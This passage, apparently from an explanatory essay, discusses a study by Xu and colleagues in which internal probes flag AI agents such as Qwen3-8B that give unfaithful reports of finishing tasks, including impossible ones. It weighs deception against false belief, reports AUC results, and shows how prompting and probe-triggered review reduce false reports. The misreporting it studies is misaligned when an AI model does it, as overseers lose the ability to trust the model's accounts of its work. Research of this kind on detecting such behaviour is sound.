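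That is well above chance, but it does not show what the model believed. The probe learned to predict a mismatch between the work and the report. It could do this by detecting that the model knows it has failed, that it has lost track of the missing file, or that it is about to finish in its usual confident way. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the estimated risk was already high early in the runs that ended in false reports. This fits difficulty with the task, or a general tendency to press on, at least as well as it fits a decision to lie about the result. Xu and colleagues decline to infer an intention to deceive, which is why they call the reports "unfaithful".

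The signal also depends on the kind of task. When Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B probe without web-search tasks, it did no better than guessing on those tasks (AUC 0.50). Adding a small number of labelled examples raised the AUC to 0.84. A general internal mark of dishonesty should have transferred to these tasks more easily.

Telling Qwen3-8B to report honestly what it could and could not verify reduced its rate of unfaithful reports on impossible tasks from 74% to 33%. Prompting it instead to review its work whenever the probe indicated a high risk reduced the rate to 16%. The model could therefore often recognise from its own history that it had failed. But it was not necessarily lying before, because the instructions may have corrected its beliefs as well as its reports.

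A more direct test would be to train a probe to detect whether the task is finished, using only runs with true reports, and then apply it to runs with false ones. For a valve robot, the probe would learn to tell from the robot's internal states whether the valve is open or closed. If the robot reported that an open valve was closed and the probe also indicated "closed", that would suggest a false belief. If the probe indicated "open", the robot probably had the right information and reported the opposite. Even then, researchers would need to show that this information affected the report, since a robot that reports "closed" by default might represent the valve correctly without using that representation.
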